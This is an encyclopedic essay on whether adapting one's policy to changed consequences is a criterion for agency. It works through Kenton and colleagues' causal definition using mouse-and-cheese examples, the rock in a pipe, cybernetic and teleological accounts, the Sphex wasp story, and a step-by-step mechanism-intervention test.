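# Policy adaptation to environmental change as a criterion for agency

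## What the criterion says and the cases it has to sort

Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists roughly agree that an agent is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. People, animals and firms are the usual examples. Which other systems count is contentious, and many writers have proposed tests to decide. Some of these tests depend on what a system would do if its situation changed. The *adaptation criterion* is the claim that a system is an agent only if it would change its policy (the rule by which its outputs depend on what it observes) if its actions influenced the world differently. The best-known formal version comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), mostly researchers at the AI company DeepMind, in *Discovering Agents*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. Their version is called the *causal definition* because they state it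 in terms of causal experiments.

### System, environment, policy, intervention

A *system* is the part of the world being examined, and its *environment* is everything else relevant to the case. The system receives observations from the environment and acts on it through outputs, also called actions. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, illustrates this with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. He sees whether it is raining and turns the sprinkler on or leaves it off. Turning it on this Tuesday is an output, while "on when it is dry, off when it rains" is a policy. The policy covers future days too, and it can stay the same while the outputs change daily.

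An *intervention* is a change someone makes from outside to one part of a system to see what else changes. Hammond and colleagues use interventions to define causal influence. Today's sprinkler influences tomorrow's grass because turning the sprinkler on would change the grass, whereas making the grass green tomorrow would not change the sprinkler today. A *causal graph* represents such influences by drawing an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

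The graph that matters most for the criterion is a small one. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can head left or right, the floor is icy, and there is cheese in one of the end squares:

turn → position → cheese

"Turn" is the direction the mouse heads, "position" is the square where it ends up, and "cheese" is whether it gets any cheese. No arrow runs directly from turn to cheese, because turn affects cheese only through position. The mouse ends up on the side it headed toward with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. So a mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and a mouse that heads left gets it with probability 0.30.

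The three variables in the graph describe what happens on a single run, so they are *object-level variables*. The numbers p and q and the mouse's policy are *mechanism variables*, which describe how each object-level variable depends on its causes across runs. Picking the mouse up once and setting it down on the left changes only that run. But suppose the cheese supply moves permanently, so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Heading right now succeeds with probability 0.30 and heading left with 0.70. The same turn has different consequences, which is what it means for actions to influence the world differently. Under the adaptation criterion, whether the mouse counts as an agent depends on whether its policy would change as well.

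### The rock in the pipe

Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No other size would reduce the flow of water more, yet nobody wants to call the rock an agent. The example, from Kenton and colleagues, illustrates *accidental optimality*, in which an output is best for some outcome but the outcome played no part in producing it.

The paper compares the rock with a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm's price, like the rock's size, is the best one for some outcome, so observing them in a single environment does not distinguish them. They differ in how they respond when the environment changes. If consumers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably charge a different price. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were widened, and water would flow past it.

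A rock is a problem for any definition that judges a system only by how well its behaviour serves some outcome, because there is nearly always an outcome that the rock serves perfectly. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing all observers that it is a rock. It also cites an old result about inferring goals from behaviour: a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. Admitting only sensible goals doesn't solve the problem, because stopping the water in a pipe is a sensible goal and a rock lodged in the pipe achieves it. The adaptation criterion deals with the rock by changing what the goal would require and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

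### Varying the output and varying the rule

A system can react to its environment without adapting to it. A lawn sprinkler with a jammed valve runs day and night. Its policy is *constant*, because its output is the same whatever the weather. A sprinkler with a rain sensor runs on dry days and shuts off on wet ones. Its output varies, but its policy is *fixed*, because the wiring from sensor to valve would stay the same whatever the water did to the lawn. Mr Jones also waters his lawn on dry days and not on wet ones, and for a whole year his record might match the sensor's day for day.

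Now someone replaces the turf with a grass that needs much less water, and tells Mr Jones. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use this change to illustrate adaptation. Mr Jones would probably change his rule for when to water, since he watered only because it made the grass green. The sensor would keep the same rule and go on opening the valve every dry day.

"Adaptive" has two reasonable usages. As Abel and colleagues observe, one can count any change of output as adaptivity, or call the same policy non-adaptive because it always gives the same action for the same input. The criterion needs the stricter usage, because under the looser one the rain sensor and a doorbell would both pass.

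Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, draw up a similar ladder. Their Class I systems react directly to the input and keep no memory. Class II systems may have memory, but they apply a transformation T that never changes: the response is R = T[I] plus noise, where I is the input. In Class III systems each response alters the transformation used next, according to some update rule G, so that

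T(next) = G(T(now), R(now)).

Kagan and colleagues propose that membership of Class III is necessary for agency, though not sufficient. Their ladder is close to the distinction between the two sprinklers and Mr Jones, but does not match it exactly. Class I and Class II both contain fixed policies, and the boundary between them is unclear, since they list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also just switch on and off, under Class II. More importantly, G need not depend on what the response achieved. Their worked example of Class III is a simulated electronic component whose sensitivity drifts with its own recent activity. Its rule changes, but the drift does not depend on any effect its current has on the outside world. The adaptation criterion is more demanding on this point, because it requires the policy to respond to a change in what the system's actions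 bring about.

### Never did and never would

The adaptation criterion concerns how a system would respond if its environment changed, which its past behavior may not show. For example, a shop in a town where nothing has changed for thirty years may have kept the same price throughout. The owner may watch demand and never have had a reason to change the price, or may have painted the sign once and be unwilling to change it whatever happens. The sales records would be the same in both cases, but only the first owner would respond to a change in demand.

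Kagan and colleagues make a related point with poker. The best player at the table can lose to bad luck, and we still think the same player would probably have won with other cards. A system can have a capacity that its actual behaviour doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues object for the same reason to a rival definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, on which an agent is roughly a system whose behaviour has a short description in terms of some objective. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock as an agent.

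A system that keeps the same policy after a change has not always failed to adapt. Some changes don't call for a new policy. Suppose the ice becomes so treacherous that the mouse usually ends up on the side it was avoiding (p = 0.25), and most of the cheese is also moved to the left (q = 0.1). The two changes cancel out, so heading right still succeeds with probability 0.70, and a mouse that keeps heading right has not failed to adapt. Ignoring a change also doesn't count against a system that had no way of discovering it. If someone swaps the turf overnight without telling Mr Jones, his watering the next morning is no evidence about whether he adapts. Hammond and colleagues state that he could pick a different policy only if he heard of the change before deciding, and the formal test includes a condition for this.

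One can find out how a system would respond to a change in the effects of its actions by making the change and watching, or by knowing enough about its workings to predict the result. Often neither is practical. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, conceded this in the discussion under the *Discovering Agents* forum post. He said the main value is that someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes clear what a claim of agency commits one to. That seems a fair defence of a definition, but it is less helpful to someone who has to judge an actual system that nobody can experiment on or take apart.

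### Four cases

Besides the rock, three other systems are useful for testing definitions of agency.

A simple thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set point and switches the heater on when the room is colder. To apply the criterion, Kenton and colleagues suggest altering the heater so that it cools the room.

One case is a mouse that has turned right on every recorded run, and the cheese has usually been there. The description deliberately leaves out what the mouse would do if the cheese moved.

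The last case is a trained neural network with frozen weights. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning adjusts them to make actions that earned reward more likely. The weights usually stop changing when training ends. In this case, the environment changes afterwards, so the network's actions no longer have the effects they had in training.

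According to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), developers fix the weights of the models underneath today's AI agents at deployment and rarely, if ever, update them. A language model's behaviour can still change, because its output also depends on its context, the text it is currently working from. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-9B streams of related tasks, 109 in all, in four environments such as a single code repository. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time on average when nothing carried over from task to task. With its weights still frozen but records of its earlier attempts in its context, it succeeded 49.4% of the time. Updating the weights as well raised the rate to 51.6%, so most of the improvement came without changing them. These results are consistent with describing the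 frozen model either as following a single fixed rule with a longer input or as having acquired a new policy from experience.

### What would count as a wrong answer

There is no agreed list of agents against which to check a definition, and people disagree widely about the thermostat. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives it as the stock example of a "simple reflex agent", a category from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, but adopts a stricter notion of agency for its own purposes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the thermostat below the minimum for being an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) sets requirements, including planning over several steps, that exclude purely reactive systems. Even under the causal definition, whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether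 we count its designers as part of the system.

We need a standard to say that a criterion misclassifies something, and there are at least three candidates. One is intuition, which works where intuitions are firm and widely shared, as they are about rocks and people, but works badly for thermostats. Roman Leventov, commenting on the forum post, thought the word "agent" was so loaded with readers' existing theories that "consequentialist" would have been a better name for the post's subject.

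Another standard, predictive usefulness, goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It counts a system as an agent if treating it as one helps predict what it does. Someone who thinks the rock is trying to stop the water will wrongly expect it to respond to a wider pipe. It would probably also be wrong to treat the firm's price as fixed and expect it to stay the same if demand collapses. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could also guide the choices an observer has to make before asking whether something is an agent, such as where to draw its boundary.

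The remaining standard is someone's purpose in identifying agents. Kenton and colleagues are concerned about AI systems that might pursue their goals in harmful ways in situations their designers did not anticipate. For that purpose, a classification is wrong if it leads to a mistaken safety analysis, whether or not it matches our intuitions about thermostats.

The rock gets the same classification under all these standards, which makes it a good test case. In other cases the standards can conflict, and sometimes none of them may give an answer. In the same forum discussion, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right or wrong answers. A counterexample to the criterion is therefore only as strong as the argument for classifying the example one way rather than the other.

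The criterion can wrongly exclude a system that is an agent or wrongly include one that is not. When stated with "only if", it is vulnerable only to the first error, because it does not imply that everything that adapts is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the stronger claim of a definition, so wrongly including non-agents also counts against them, and they accept that their procedure can produce false positives unless some fairly strong assumptions hold. Which error is worse depends on what the classification is for. For someone screening AI systems for dangerous goals, missing an agent is presumably worse than investigating a non-agent such as a thermostat. Kagan and colleagues worry about the opposite error, because people who mistake a convincing imitation for an agent may assign it moral responsibility, or moral claims of its own.

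## The argument for the criterion: acting because of the consequences

Kenton and colleagues argue for the adaptation criterion from an idea they take from Dennett, that what sets agents apart is that reasons move their outputs. With the intermediate steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent acts for reasons.
2. To act for a reason is to act because one expects the act to bring about an outcome one wants.
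3. So if the agent had expected a different outcome from the act, it would have acted differently.
4. If an agent's acts came to have different effects, and it could learn of this, it would expect different outcomes.
5. So if its acts had different effects, and it could learn of this, it would act differently.

Every step of the argument applies to the profit-maximising firm, which might charge $20 now, and $15 if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. The argument stops applying to the rock in the pipe at step 2, because the rock has no expectations about the water.

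### Weak points in the argument

Step 1 is too strong if taken literally, since people sometimes drum their fingers or hum for no reason. The argument needs only the weaker claim that an agent does some things for reasons. Even that claim is disputable, because some philosophers count single-celled organisms as agents, and it is hard to believe that a single cell has reasons.

Kenton and colleagues put the words "expects it" and "knew" in quotation marks, presumably so that the argument can cover systems without literal beliefs. But if a system "expects" profit merely in the sense that it would change its price when another price became more profitable, then step 3 is true by definition and doesn't independently support the criterion. The argument is stronger when there is some other way to find out what a system expects, such as reading the firm's sales forecasts.

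Step 2 treats every reason as a reason about consequences. But someone may return a borrowed book because she promised to, without caring what happens to it. We could call "having kept the promise" the outcome she wants, but returning the book is keeping the promise. It doesn't cause that outcome the way a price causes profit, so an experimenter has no causal effect to vary. A defender can reply that hardly anyone acts only on such reasons. The same woman chooses her bus because it goes to her friend's house, and would choose another if the route changed.

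Step 3, which moves from "because" to a counterfactual, is the most open to attack. Suppose a commuter takes the train because it is cheaper than driving. The fare doubles and she still takes it, because she likes to read on the way. Cheapness was her reason before, but her choice didn't depend on it, since her liking for reading on the train would have been enough. The same problem comes up for causes in general. If two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the first throw caused the breakage, although the second stone would have broken the window anyway.

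A change may also be too small to change which action is best. In the mouse example, with the ice unchanged, heading right succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.5q, where q is the probability that the cheese is on the right. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability of success falls from 0.70 to 0.55, but heading left would succeed with probability only 0.45. A mouse that cares only about cheese should still head right. Its choice should change only once q drops below 0.5.

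These cases suggest weakening step 3 to say that some change in the expected consequences would lead the agent to act differently. The commuter would stop taking the train if it became expensive and too crowded to read on. Harry Frankfurt's cases, in which a hidden backup guarantees the same act whatever the agent's reasons, challenge even this version. Under this version, one change of policy in response to changed effects is good evidence that a system acts because of consequences, but one failure to change policy is poor evidence that it doesn't, because the experimenter may have picked the wrong change in effects.

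Step 4 connects an agent's expectations with the facts, and this connection can fail. A man who dances for rain believes the dance works, though it has never affected the weather. If it began to work, he would keep dancing as before, because his belief would stay the same. He would be more likely to stop if he learned that it didn't work. So an agent with stubborn false beliefs can act for reasons and still respond to few real changes in the effects of its actions.

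The criterion requires a system's policy to adapt, but the argument's conclusion is only about its acts. A sprinkler with a rain sensor acts differently on wet days while following the same rule. To support the criterion, the argument has to concern environmental changes that the existing rule doesn't already handle as ordinary inputs. The argument also supports only the "only if" half of the causal definition.

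### Feedback and its successors

Explaining an act by its consequences can seem to reverse causation, because the consequences come after the act. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought this was why many scientists rejected teleology, the explanation of things by their goals. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes his remark that they equated it with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". Several twentieth-century writers tried to avoid this problem by describing goal-directed behaviour as a pattern that anyone could observe.

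The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made an influential early attempt. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls the system's output so that the gap shrinks.

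Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose of its own. They thought a clock has no such purpose, even though its maker had one in mind, because its movement is not directed toward a final condition. Nor does a gun, since people can fire it at random. They also distinguished degrees of sophistication in purposeful behaviour. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. They avoided the problem of backward causation by holding that whether behaviour is purposeful does not depend on whether its causes come before or after it.

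A homing torpedo would probably fail the adaptation criterion. Suppose someone crosses its steering cables, so that the signal for a left turn now turns it right. With the target on its left, the torpedo signals left and swings right, which puts the target further to its left, so it signals left again. It keeps applying the same rule as it veers off. Negative feedback requires the output to depend on the error, whereas the adaptation criterion requires that dependence to change when the outputs have different effects. Kenton and colleagues say that one can read their definition as either an alternative to the cybernetic one or an elaboration of it, but compared with the 1943 essay, it looks like an alternative.

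Another difficulty for the feedback account is that it relies on signals from the goal, which may be absent. As the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959, a cat may crouch at a mousehole when there is no mouse inside to send signals. The account also takes the target as given. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* argues that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter.

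Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), proposed a more exact account that he called *directive correlation*. It relates a response, a simultaneous condition of the environment and a later goal. The response and the condition must share an earlier cause. If that cause had been different, within some range, both would have been different in a way that still produced the goal. For an anti-aircraft gun that follows its target, the shared cause is the aircraft's earlier course, which determines both where the aircraft goes and where the gun points. Directive correlation requires that the gun would also have hit the aircraft on the other courses in the range.

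Like the adaptation criterion, Sommerhoff's condition rules out accidental optimality, but it varies the circumstances that a response has to match, not the effects of the response. The sprinkler with the rain sensor satisfies this condition quite well. The weather affects both the lawn's need for water and the position of the valve, and over a range of weather the two combine to keep the grass moist. Yet the sensor would keep following the same rule if the water began to kill the grass.

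Nagel gave two signs of a goal-directed system. *Plasticity* means the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistence* means it makes up for disturbances along the way. Critics objected that a marble in a bowl seems to have both, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns there if nudged. Nagel was wary of treating goal-directedness as special to living things. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he pointed out that physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological language, using principles on which some quantity takes an extreme value.

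He dealt with cases like the marble by requiring that the disturbance and the compensation be independent variables. The air temperature and the rate at which a person sweats could in principle occur in any combination, and it takes a special mechanism to coordinate them, whereas the force that returns the marble follows directly from how far it has moved. This separates the two cases, though whether two variables count as independent may depend on how one describes the system. The adaptation criterion excludes the marble more simply. If someone turns the bowl upside down, the marble still rolls downhill, which now takes it to the floor instead of returning it to its place.

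### Wright's formula

Feedback, directive correlation and Nagel's two signs all describe what goal-directed behaviour looks like. Larry Wright, in work of the 1970s that built on a proposal by Charles Taylor, concentrated on why the behaviour occurs. On his formula, a system does B for the sake of G if and only if

(i) B tends to bring about G, and
(ii) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

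Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, describes clause (ii) as a case in which a causal connection is itself a cause, because B's tendency to produce G helps to produce B.

Wright's account is very close to the causal definition, as the mouse example shows. Let B be heading right and G be getting the cheese. With the original settings of the ice and the cheese, heading right succeeds 70% of the time, so clause (i) is true. Clause (ii) is true if that success rate is part of why the mouse heads right. Kenton and colleagues' graph represents clause (ii) with two arrows into the mouse's policy, one from p (for the ice) and one from q (for the cheese). The ordinary arrows run from turn to position to cheese, while these two run from facts about position and cheese back to the rule for choosing the turn. Kenton and colleagues compare this with Scott Garrabrant's description of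 agents as ways for the future to influence the past. They also add a test of clause (ii) to Wright's account, which is to change p or q in a way the mouse can learn of and see whether its policy changes.

The graph also helps with a dispute about clause (ii). The philosopher Ruth Millikan objected that a fact about what B does now cannot cause B to be there now. She proposed that B occurs because *past* instances of B brought about G. Wright rejected the amendment, and Koons defends him by arguing that B's tendency to bring about G is a timeless fact about how the world works, rather than a fact about the present occasion, and can help explain B. The mouse example suggests a less metaphysical answer. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly and letting it learn from earlier runs. The value of q stays the same throughout, and the mouse learns about it from the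 results of earlier runs, which then shape what it does in the present one, so every step runs forward in time. Millikan's version is roughly right for this mouse. But a person who reads a notice that the cheese has moved can respond before making any attempt, so past instances are not the only way for a tendency to influence behaviour.

Clause (i) creates a problem that the causal definition avoids. Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, raises the case of behaviour aimed at impossible goals, and also denies that intentional human action fits Wright's formula. An alchemist heats lead in order to make gold, but heating lead has no tendency to make gold, so on Wright's formula he isn't doing it for the sake of gold. The adaptation criterion doesn't require success. If some other procedure did produce gold and the alchemist heard of it, he would use that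 instead.

Wright's "because" can also refer to how a behaviour was acquired, while the adaptation criterion concerns how the system would respond to a change. Ringen, in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, argues that some behaviour that animals learn from its consequences counts as goal-directed on Wright's analysis. A rat that learned to press a lever because pressing brought food plausibly satisfies clause (ii). If the habit has since become so firm that the rat would keep pressing a disconnected lever forever, it still learned to press because of the food, but it no longer adapts to the change.

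The most damaging objection to Wright is that his formula covers too many cases. Koons discusses ice that holds open a crevice in a rock. The ice is there because the crevice is open, and the crevice is open because the ice is there, so the ice is there because it tends to keep the crevice open. Water that flows fast enough to stop its channel from silting up satisfies the formula in the same way. To exclude such cases, Andrew Woodfield required that the behaviour also contribute to the system's welfare, which ice doesn't have. Mark Bedau distinguished a weaker form of such a condition, which requires only that the effect be good, from a stronger form, which requires that its being good be part of the reason why the behaviour occurs.

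The causal definition doesn't mention welfare, so it needs another way to exclude the ice. Replacing "because" with a counterfactual doesn't exclude it, since the counterfactual seems to be true. If ice stopped holding crevices open, this crevice would close and the ice would not be there. A defender has to say that the presence of ice is not an output and that the ice has no policy. That is plausible, but then the result depends largely on which variables are chosen before anyone applies the test.

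### The wasp that repeats herself

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, and then comes out to pull the cricket in. In 1963 Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, described what happens if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to Wooldridge, an experimenter once moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

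Douglas Hofstadter quoted the passage in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but turns out to be mechanical. Dennett drew on the story for thirty years. In *Elbow Room* (1984) he used it to express a worry about free will, that humans may be sphexish too, only less obviously. The story fits the adaptation criterion closely because the inspection looks like a sensible precaution until an experimenter changes its consequences and the wasp carries on as before.

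However, *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) shows that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who devised the test and reported it in 1879, saw one wasp repeat her visit forty times. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a wasp that dragged the cricket straight in on the fifth occasion. On their last day with her, she made seven more visits before giving up the inspection. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, reported both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in a single paragraph, but Wooldridge included only the forty repetitions.

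Later studies found a similar spread. In a related genus that hunts caterpillars, one species repeated the visit up to twenty times, and another no more than three or four. In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions around the burrow in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen of the wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

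So it is false that *Sphex* wasps always repeat the routine, and the story is a poor example of a system that never adapts. But the wasps that stopped repeating it may not have adapted in the sense the criterion requires. A wasp might skip the inspection because she kept losing the prey when she went inside, or because any response weakens after enough repetition. To tell these apart, one would want to compare her with a wasp that makes the same number of visits without losing her prey.

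The wasps that kept going are also ambiguous. Walter Teschner, who studied the caterpillar hunters in the 1950s, noticed that some use the visit to turn around inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grip the prey. Brockmann thought repeated visits were almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. If they are right, the visit is still useful after the experimenter moves the prey, and repeating it may be the best rule available to the wasp. The wasp would then be like the mouse that keeps going right even though the cheese has become somewhat less likely to be there.

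Keijzer suggests two reasons why the story has lasted despite the evidence. It suits both people who think minds differ in kind from mechanisms and people who think minds are mechanisms. It may also have lasted because people tend to stop seeing something as an agent once an experimenter has complete control of it. If he is right about the second reason, people already apply something like the adaptation criterion by instinct, but too hastily, since they stop calling something an agent after a single kind of test.

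### Agency without reasons

The argument from reasons begins with human agents. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers usually take intentional human action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. The philosopher of mind Tyler Burge starts instead with simpler organisms. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he holds that agency probably extends down to single-celled organisms such as amoebae and paramecia.

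Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, examines Burge's account of agency in detail. Burge begins with examples such as swimming, eating, mating and navigating. He thinks these are all "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" and come from its central behavioural capacities. Sneezing, shivering and a deer's freezing in the headlights involve the whole animal but don't come from those capacities, so he doesn't count them as actions. He allows that agency at the most basic level may be "just reaction", so he doesn't exclude them for being inflexible. He also doesn't require an agent to have beliefs, desires or intentions.

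Such an organism could be an agent for Burge and still fail the adaptation criterion. A paramecium might swim toward a chemical because food is usually found near it. If someone rearranges the dish so that swimming toward the chemical leads away from the food, a paramecium that cannot learn will follow the chemical until it starves. It isn't an agent on the adaptation criterion, but Burge's account implies that it acted throughout and was unlucky in its surroundings.

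A defender of the criterion might attack Burge's account. Pollon argues that it is unclear what "central behavioural capacities" could be in a single cell. He finds that on the most straightforward biological readings, every behaviour counts as an action, including those Burge wants to exclude. Adjusting the account to fit the examples brings back the mental representations that Burge wanted to do without. This objection weakens Burge's theory more than his examples. Pollon thinks that very simple organisms are agents. His cases are a single-celled alga and a tiny crustacean, which use several senses to find the place that best balances their needs. This behaviour is more impressive than following a single chemical, but one fixed rule with several inputs could produce it.

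Some biologists would be happy not to count such organisms as agents. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, reject the view that every organism has a capacity for self-determining, goal-directed activity that neither its physiology nor natural selection can explain. But their criticism doesn't settle whether paramecia are agents, because Burge could accept that physiology explains everything a paramecium does and still call its swimming an action.

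A better reply is to limit the claim. Kenton and colleagues call being moved by reasons the central feature of agency "for our purposes", and their purpose is to find systems that might pursue a goal in harmful ways. A paramecium that cannot change how it swims when its swimming stops working is not much like those systems. Kenton and colleagues can accept Burge's use of the word "agent" and still keep the distinction. But the adaptation criterion would then describe only one important kind of agent, not a requirement for being an agent.

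A defender of the criterion who wants to count paramecia as agents can include their evolution as part of the system. If swimming toward the chemical had led away from food for thousands of generations, natural selection would presumably have favoured a different response. The paramecium then meets the criterion, but only because its lineage adapts, while the individual cell in the dish keeps swimming the wrong way.

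## The causal test, step by step

Testing whether a mouse or a paramecium meets the adaptation criterion requires deciding what to change, what to hold fixed and what to count as a response. Kenton and colleagues formalize these choices in a procedure. It takes a list of variables and the results of experiments on them, and identifies which variables influence which. It then labels some of them as *decision variables*, which an agent controls, and others as *utility variables*, which an agent tries to influence for their own sake. On the causal definition, a system contains an agent if the procedure finds a decision variable in it.

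### A graph with two layers

The graph from turn to position to cheese describes a single run. A *mechanised causal model* adds a second layer that gives each object-level variable one mechanism variable of its own. The mechanism of turn is the mouse's policy, the mechanism of position is the ice, with parameter p, and the mechanism of cheese is the cheese supply, with parameter q. An arrow runs from each mechanism to its object-level variable, because the mechanism fixes how that variable depends on its causes.

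Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another. Kenton and colleagues call these *mechanism edges* and use them to identify agents. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't influence each other. For example, air gets colder with altitude in much the same way in mountainous Peru and the flat Netherlands, so the law relating altitude to temperature doesn't depend on how much high ground there is. The assumption is false for a mouse that goes after cheese, because moving the cheese supply changes the mouse's policy. The statistician Philip Dawid drew similar two-layer graphs in 2002 and accepted that mechanisms might influence each other, but he didn't study those influences.

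Mechanism edges can form a loop in this kind of model, unlike object-level arrows. For example, two rival shops may each consider the other's pricing policy when setting prices, so each policy influences the other.

### Changes the system can learn about

An experimenter can intervene on either layer. Placing the mouse on the left in one run is an object-level intervention. It happens after the mouse has its policy, so the mouse cannot adapt. A *mechanism intervention* changes a mechanism variable, such as the ice or the cheese supply, in a way that lets the system under test learn of the change and respond.

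The system must be able to learn of the change, a condition that a one-line definition can easily omit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes a wording that includes it, on which agents would adapt if they were "aware that their decisions influenced the world" differently. Telling a person about the change is usually enough. For the mouse, Kenton and colleagues suggest repetition. The experimenter keeps p and q at their new values on every run, waits until the mouse has stopped learning, and then records which way it turns over many further runs. Measuring its policy exactly would take infinitely many runs.

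When there are several agents, it also matters which of them know about the intervention. Earlier work on causal games (causal models with one or more decision-makers) assumed that either all the agents learn of an intervention before choosing their policies or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that only some agents can see, such as a new tax that only one of two competing firms has heard about.

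The procedure also needs a way to cut a variable off from its causes. A *structural mechanism intervention* on a variable V sets its mechanism so that V no longer depends on its object-level causes:

Pr(V | causes of V, intervention) = Pr(V | intervention).

If the ice is so slippery that p = 0.5, the mouse ends up on either side with equal probability whichever way it heads, so its position no longer depends on its turn. Carrying the mouse to the right-hand square on every run would also remove this dependence. In both cases, the mouse must be able to discover that its turn no longer matters.

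### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows by *leave-one-out discovery*. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter sets every variable except V, then changes only W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. There is an arrow if and only if it changes under at least one setting of the other variables. The experimenter repeats this for every ordered pair of variables, or thirty pairs for the mouse's six variables.

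Most of the thirty results are unsurprising. The mouse's policy doesn't affect the ice, for instance, and the ice doesn't affect the cheese supply. The pairs that matter are the ones where V is the policy. To predict those results, we need to know when the mouse has a reason to switch. The chance of success from heading right, minus the chance from heading left, is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

At the original settings, this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the difference between 0.70 and 0.30. Heading right is better when p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it, and heading left is better when one is above and the other below. If either equals 0.5, the direction makes no difference.

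The table gives the results for two mice. The adaptive mouse cares only about cheese, has time to learn each new setting, and heads right when both directions are equally good. The other mouse always heads right.

| Experiment | p | q | Success heading right | Success heading left | Adaptive mouse | Always-right mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |
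| Cheese moved | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| Ice changed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| Turn cut off from position | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right | right |
| Turn cut off, cheese moved | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right | right |
| Position cut off from cheese | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right | right |
| Position cut off, ice changed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | right | right |

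When the cheese moves and the ice stays the same, the adaptive mouse switches from right to left, so there is a mechanism edge from the cheese supply to the mouse's policy. The mouse also switches when the ice changes and the cheese supply stays the same, so there is another edge from the ice to the mouse's policy.

### Two tests for a goal

These two edges show that the mouse's policy responds to both the cheese supply and the ice. They don't show which edge concerns something the mouse wants, or whether the policy responds because of what turning achieves. Kenton and colleagues therefore put each mechanism edge through two further tests, called here the own-sake test and the influence test. An edge that passes both is a *terminal edge*.

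The *own-sake test* checks whether the policy still responds to a variable's mechanism once that variable has no further effects. Cheese has no effects in this model, so there are none to remove, and the edge from the cheese supply passes. Position does affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. Setting q = 0.5 removes that effect, because each end square then has the cheese half the time. The last two rows of the table show that the mouse now ignores the ice. It cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, so the edge from the ice fails.

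An edge passes the *influence test* if the policy stops responding once the system's own output has no effects. Setting p = 0.5 makes turning useless, and the fourth and fifth rows show that the mouse then heads right wherever the cheese is, so the edge from the cheese supply passes this test as well. The test would exclude a mouse that has no interest in food but leans away from strong smells by reflex. Moving the cheese would change which way this mouse turns, so there would be a mechanism edge. But the edge would fail the influence test, because the mouse would keep leaning away from the smell even if turning never moved it anywhere.

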